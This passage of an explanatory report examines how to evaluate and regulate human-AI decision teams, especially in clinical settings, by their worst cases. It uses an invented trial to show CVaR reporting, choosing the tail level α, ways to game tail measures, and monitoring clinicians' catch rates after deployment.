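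That last finding is the most serious for a study of worst cases. A simulator can rank assistants well on average and still miss the one reply in 1,000 that a real person would dangerously misunderstand. It may also share the AI's blind spots, since the two language models that Shi and colleagues compared tended to make the same mistakes. A simulator would also have to become less vigilant when errors are rare. Wang and Hu started a fresh conversation with their sampled models for every question, so a run of correct answers could not make the models less vigilant.

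Simulated users are more promising for finding dangerous situations than for measuring how often people fail in them. A developer could run 100,000 simulated conversations, pick out those that ended badly, and show the AI's side of them to real people. Little time is lost if people avoid the mistake, and if they make it too, the developer has found a real failure, though its frequency in practice would still be unknown.

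## What should a study report before the team is put to work?

Few trials of human-AI teams publish enough information for a reader to judge the team by its worst cases. As of December 2026, no regulator or reporting guideline appears to require them to.

The human-oversight rule in the European Union's AI Act, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. Suppliers must enable the people overseeing such a system to understand its limitations, override its output and remain aware of automation bias, but they don't have to test whether those people catch its errors. Awareness may not be enough, since the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had 20 hours of training and still did much worse when the advice was wrong.

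When an AI system identifies people remotely, such as by matching faces in camera footage, two people must generally verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. This guards against one person's mistake. But both check the same AI match, and suppliers don't have to measure how often both accept a wrong one.

The accuracy rule in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires suppliers to declare how accurate their system is and which measures they used. It doesn't specify a measure, and the figure describes the AI rather than the people using it, so reporting the AI's average accuracy alone would probably be enough to comply.

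Neither rule applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable in July, citing delays to the technical standards that suppliers need. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products such as medical devices. The standard on human oversight was still a draft when public comments closed in October 2026. The edition from DIN, Germany's standards body, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a clause on testing for automation bias. The clause is less than a page long, but it could lead suppliers to measure the bias instead of only warning people about it.

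The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025 and put the final version on a lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI and how to monitor them after they go on sale. Amoei and colleagues note that guidance on clinical AI consistently calls for human oversight but rarely specifies how to tell whether that oversight is working.

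Guidelines for clinical researchers come closer to covering worst cases. Under CONSORT-AI (2020), which covers randomised trials, researchers should describe any analysis of performance errors or explain why they did none. Under DECIDE-AI (2022), which covers early clinical studies, they should report how often significant errors occurred and how far users agreed with the AI. Neither guideline requires a measure of worst-case performance. Amoei and colleagues know of no reporting standard for clinical AI that requires studies to report how often the clinician and the AI fail on the same case.

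Regulators may ask for so little because they treat the clinician as the safeguard. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that AI in medical imaging usually advises a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient, whereas safety engineers generally expect a system to be safe without human intervention. It recommends that manufacturers show a system is sufficiently safe before it is broadly used. If a manufacturer relies on clinicians to catch the AI's errors, its evidence should include how often clinicians catch them.

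### A minimal report

Suppose that 40 clinicians each decide 100 cases with an AI's advice and 100 other cases without it, with the cases assigned at random. Before the trial, a panel assigns a loss of 1 to a minor error, 50 to a serious error and 1,000 to a catastrophic error. The AI also processes the unaided cases, but the clinicians don't see its output. A minimal report of this invented trial follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

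| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Minor errors | 200 | 320 |
| Serious errors | 32 | 40 |
| Catastrophic errors | 0 | 0 |
| Mean loss | 0.45 (0.31 to 0.59) | 0.58 (0.43 to 0.73) |
| CVaR at 95% | 8.8 (6.1 to 11.5) | 10.8 (7.8 to 13.8) |
| Cases the AI got wrong | 200 | 200 |
| Clinicians' errors on those cases | 120 (24 serious) | 50 (8 serious) |
| Serious errors by the five clinicians who made the most | 12 | 14 |
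| Highest catastrophe rate not excluded | 7.5 in 10,000 | 7.5 in 10,000 |

Most papers would lead with the error rate, which fell from 9.0% to 5.8% with the AI, far more than chance would explain. The evidence that the AI reduces severe errors is much weaker. CVaR is 2.0 lower with the AI, but the interval for that difference runs from 6.0 lower to 2.1 higher, and even that interval assumes that all the decisions are independent.

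The panel has to set the loss scale before anyone sees the results, because the choice of scale can change which team scores better, as it does for Teams A and B. Publishing the number of errors at each level lets readers apply their own weights. If losses vary continuously, the researchers can publish the full list of losses instead.

A hospital also needs the same figures for the unaided baseline, since a CVaR of 8.8 means little by itself. Running the AI silently on the unaided cases adds a comparison that most trials lack. On cases the AI got wrong, clinicians made 24 serious errors with its advice and 8 without. On the other 3,800 cases in each group, they made 8 with it and 32 without. The AI therefore prevented many serious errors and caused others, which cannot be seen from the totals of 32 and 40 alone. The same rows give the joint failures (120, with the AI) and overlapping errors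 (50, without it).

A study should report how much serious errors vary between clinicians, next to the variation expected from chance. Five of the 40 clinicians made 12 of the 32 serious errors with the AI, but if all 40 had the same error rate, the five with the most errors would typically make about 12 anyway. The count alone therefore doesn't show that those five need retraining.

The last row is the easiest to leave out because no catastrophes occurred. But by the rule of three, observing none in 4,000 decisions doesn't exclude a rate of 7.5 in 10,000. Catastrophes at that rate would add 0.75 to the mean loss, more than all the observed errors contributed, and would raise the CVaR from 8.8 to about 24. The confidence intervals in the table don't account for this because they are based only on losses that occurred.

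### Choosing α and the headline figure

The tail should be larger than the share of cases with the harm that matters most. In the invented trial, the worst 1% of unaided decisions are 40 serious errors, so CVaR at 99% is 50, and it would still be 50 if serious errors doubled. The Swedish screening trial has the same problem at 99.9%, because the tail is about 53 women in each group and both groups had more missed cancers than that. If a missed cancer has a loss of 20, CVaR is 20 with and without AI, so it can't show a difference between the groups.

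The tail should also be smaller than the share of cases with any error. A 10% tail would cover 400 decisions in the invented trial, enough to include every error in either group. CVaR would then be exactly ten times the mean loss and provide no additional information. Serious errors occurred in about 1% of decisions and errors of any kind in 6% to 9%, so a 5% tail falls between the two. A hospital can estimate both rates from its records or a pilot and choose α before the trial starts.

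CVaR is worth reporting only if the study includes enough decisions. The estimate of 8.8 depends mainly on 32 serious errors, which give it a standard error of about 16%. A trial of 400 decisions would contain about three such errors, too few for a reliable estimate at any α. Researchers who expect fewer than about ten errors of the kind they care about would do better to report the count and an upper bound on the rate.

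A researcher who chooses α after seeing the results can often determine which team looks better. Suppose one team has a loss of 10 in 4% of cases, and another has a loss of 50 in 0.5%. CVaR at 95% is 8 for the first team and 5 for the second, but at 99% it is 10 and 25, so the second team's supplier would prefer to report 95%. Researchers can prevent this by registering one level in advance as the main result and publishing the whole loss distribution, so that anyone can calculate CVaR at other levels.

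Tests of AI alone also leave room to choose a measure after seeing the results. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 language models 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They scored 100% if one success over several tries was enough, and averaged 85.8% if they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related versions of a prompt. All three figures are accurate, and a developer who could choose among them afterwards would have little reason to publish the lowest. For the weakest model, the most lenient and strictest scores were 80 points apart.

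Some of the drop would occur even if errors were random. A model that fails at random on 3% of tries will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the test from prompts on which at least one of five models had already made an error, so the scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use. The scores don't measure harm either, because the test assigns no loss to errors such as miscounting mugs. But inconsistent advice is a problem for a team, and researchers could easily measure it by running the AI several times on each case in a trial and reporting how often its advice changed.

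### Ways to game a tail measure

The easiest way to lower CVaR is to remove awkward cases. Suppose the researchers in the invented trial exclude the 200 cases in each group that the AI got wrong, on the grounds that the images were poor. CVaR at 95% falls from 8.8 to 2.7 with the AI, but only from 10.8 to 9.3 without it. The AI now appears to reduce losses in the tail by more than two-thirds, though the researchers removed only 5% of cases. The exclusion is reasonable if they set the rule in advance and the hospital also doesn't use the AI on poor images. Otherwise, the excluded cases belong in the results. Adding easy cases can also lower CVaR, so the report should describe how the researchers selected every case.

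Limiting the highest possible loss is harder to object to, because without a limit a trial can't put an upper bound on CVaR. But a low limit makes disasters look like ordinary mistakes. If the highest loss on the scale were 10, Team B's CVaR at 99% would be 1.9 instead of 100.9. A short written account of each of the worst cases would let readers see whether a death had received the same score as a delayed appointment.

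A team can also pass its difficult cases to someone else. Suppose the team in the invented trial sends its 400 hardest cases to a specialist, including 30 of the 32 it would otherwise get seriously wrong. Its score on the remaining cases will be excellent. But if the specialist also gets 30 of the 400 seriously wrong, patients are no better off, and some have waited longer. The study should therefore follow every case to its final outcome, count any harm from the delay, and report the share of cases passed on.

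Suppliers can also tune a system to a test they have seen. Kelly and colleagues made this harder by publishing only about a fifth of their prompts. A hospital can keep its own test cases private and reserve some for later versions of the AI.

### Setting limits without rejecting useful tools

Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to decide in advance what would make them reject a model. In their scheme, the model must be accurate enough and share few errors with clinicians. The harm from errors that only the model makes must also be manageable, and clinicians must keep their independent judgement.

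A limit that ignores the unaided baseline can reject a team that would help patients. The model in Amoei and colleagues' example fails their audit because of overlapping errors, yet at the acceptance rates assumed earlier it would cut the error rate from 9.5% to 5.7%, or 38 fewer errors in every 1,000 cases. The clinician would have gotten the overlapping cases wrong anyway, so those errors mainly limit how much the model can help. A wrong answer from the model could still do harm, though, by stopping an unsure clinician from asking a colleague. Errors that only the model makes are the more direct danger, and a limit on the additional severe harm from them would be easier to justify.

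Requiring proof that the AI reduces serious errors can also do harm. Suppose a hospital makes 40,000 decisions a year like those in the invented trial. If the trial's estimates are right, each year without the AI would bring about 80 more serious errors and 1,200 more minor ones. But the data are also compatible with the AI causing nearly 90 extra serious errors a year. Detecting a fall in serious errors from 1% to 0.8% with 80% power would take about 35,000 decisions in each group, nearly nine times as many as the trial had.

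A gradual introduction is probably better than either refusing the AI or giving it to everyone. The hospital could give it to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, as Penda did in Nairobi, and would have 35,000 decisions in each group in less than two years. Patients would get some of the benefit in the meantime, and the hospital could stop if severe errors rose. This reasoning doesn't extend to disasters that nobody could recover from, which need a safeguard before anyone uses the system.

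The hospital could also restrict the AI to some kinds of case. Amoei and colleagues suggest this if the overlapping errors are concentrated in groups the hospital can identify. In the invented trial, nobody can know beforehand which cases the AI will get wrong, but if most of the 200 came from one scanner, the hospital could stop using the AI on that scanner's images. It should first check that the pattern holds in new cases, since it may have arisen by chance.

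### Counting the errors that people catch

After introducing the AI, a hospital can count near misses, cases in which the clinician corrected an AI error. There were 80 in the invented trial. If the AI later made as many errors as before but clinicians caught only 20% of them instead of 40%, near misses would fall to 40 and joint failures would rise from 120 to 160. Managers might conclude from the fall in near misses that the AI had improved, and the hospital might not notice any of the extra joint failures.

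To tell these explanations apart, the hospital has to measure how often the AI is wrong by having independent reviewers check a random sample of decisions, including those nobody objected to. To detect a fall from 40% to 20% in the share of AI errors caught, with 80% power, it needs about 80 errors from before the change and 80 from after it. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, reviewers would have to check about 1,600 decisions in each period.

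Amoei and colleagues recommend concentrating ordinary reviews on risky cases, such as unusual illnesses or answers with unsupported citations, instead of checking a fixed share of all cases. This should find more errors for the same effort, but it can't show how common errors are, so the hospital also needs the random sample. Amoei and colleagues would use adjudicated samples to watch for *complementarity drift*, their term for a model becoming more accurate on average but a worse partner. This can happen because the model's remaining errors increasingly fall on cases that clinicians also find hard, or because clinicians have learned to defer to it.

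They also recommend giving named people the authority to pause the AI and auditing every major new version afresh. Both depend on information the supplier holds. They therefore advise hospitals to buy the system only if they get access to its logs and a signed account of how it is known to fail, and to secure the right to test it silently on their own cases.
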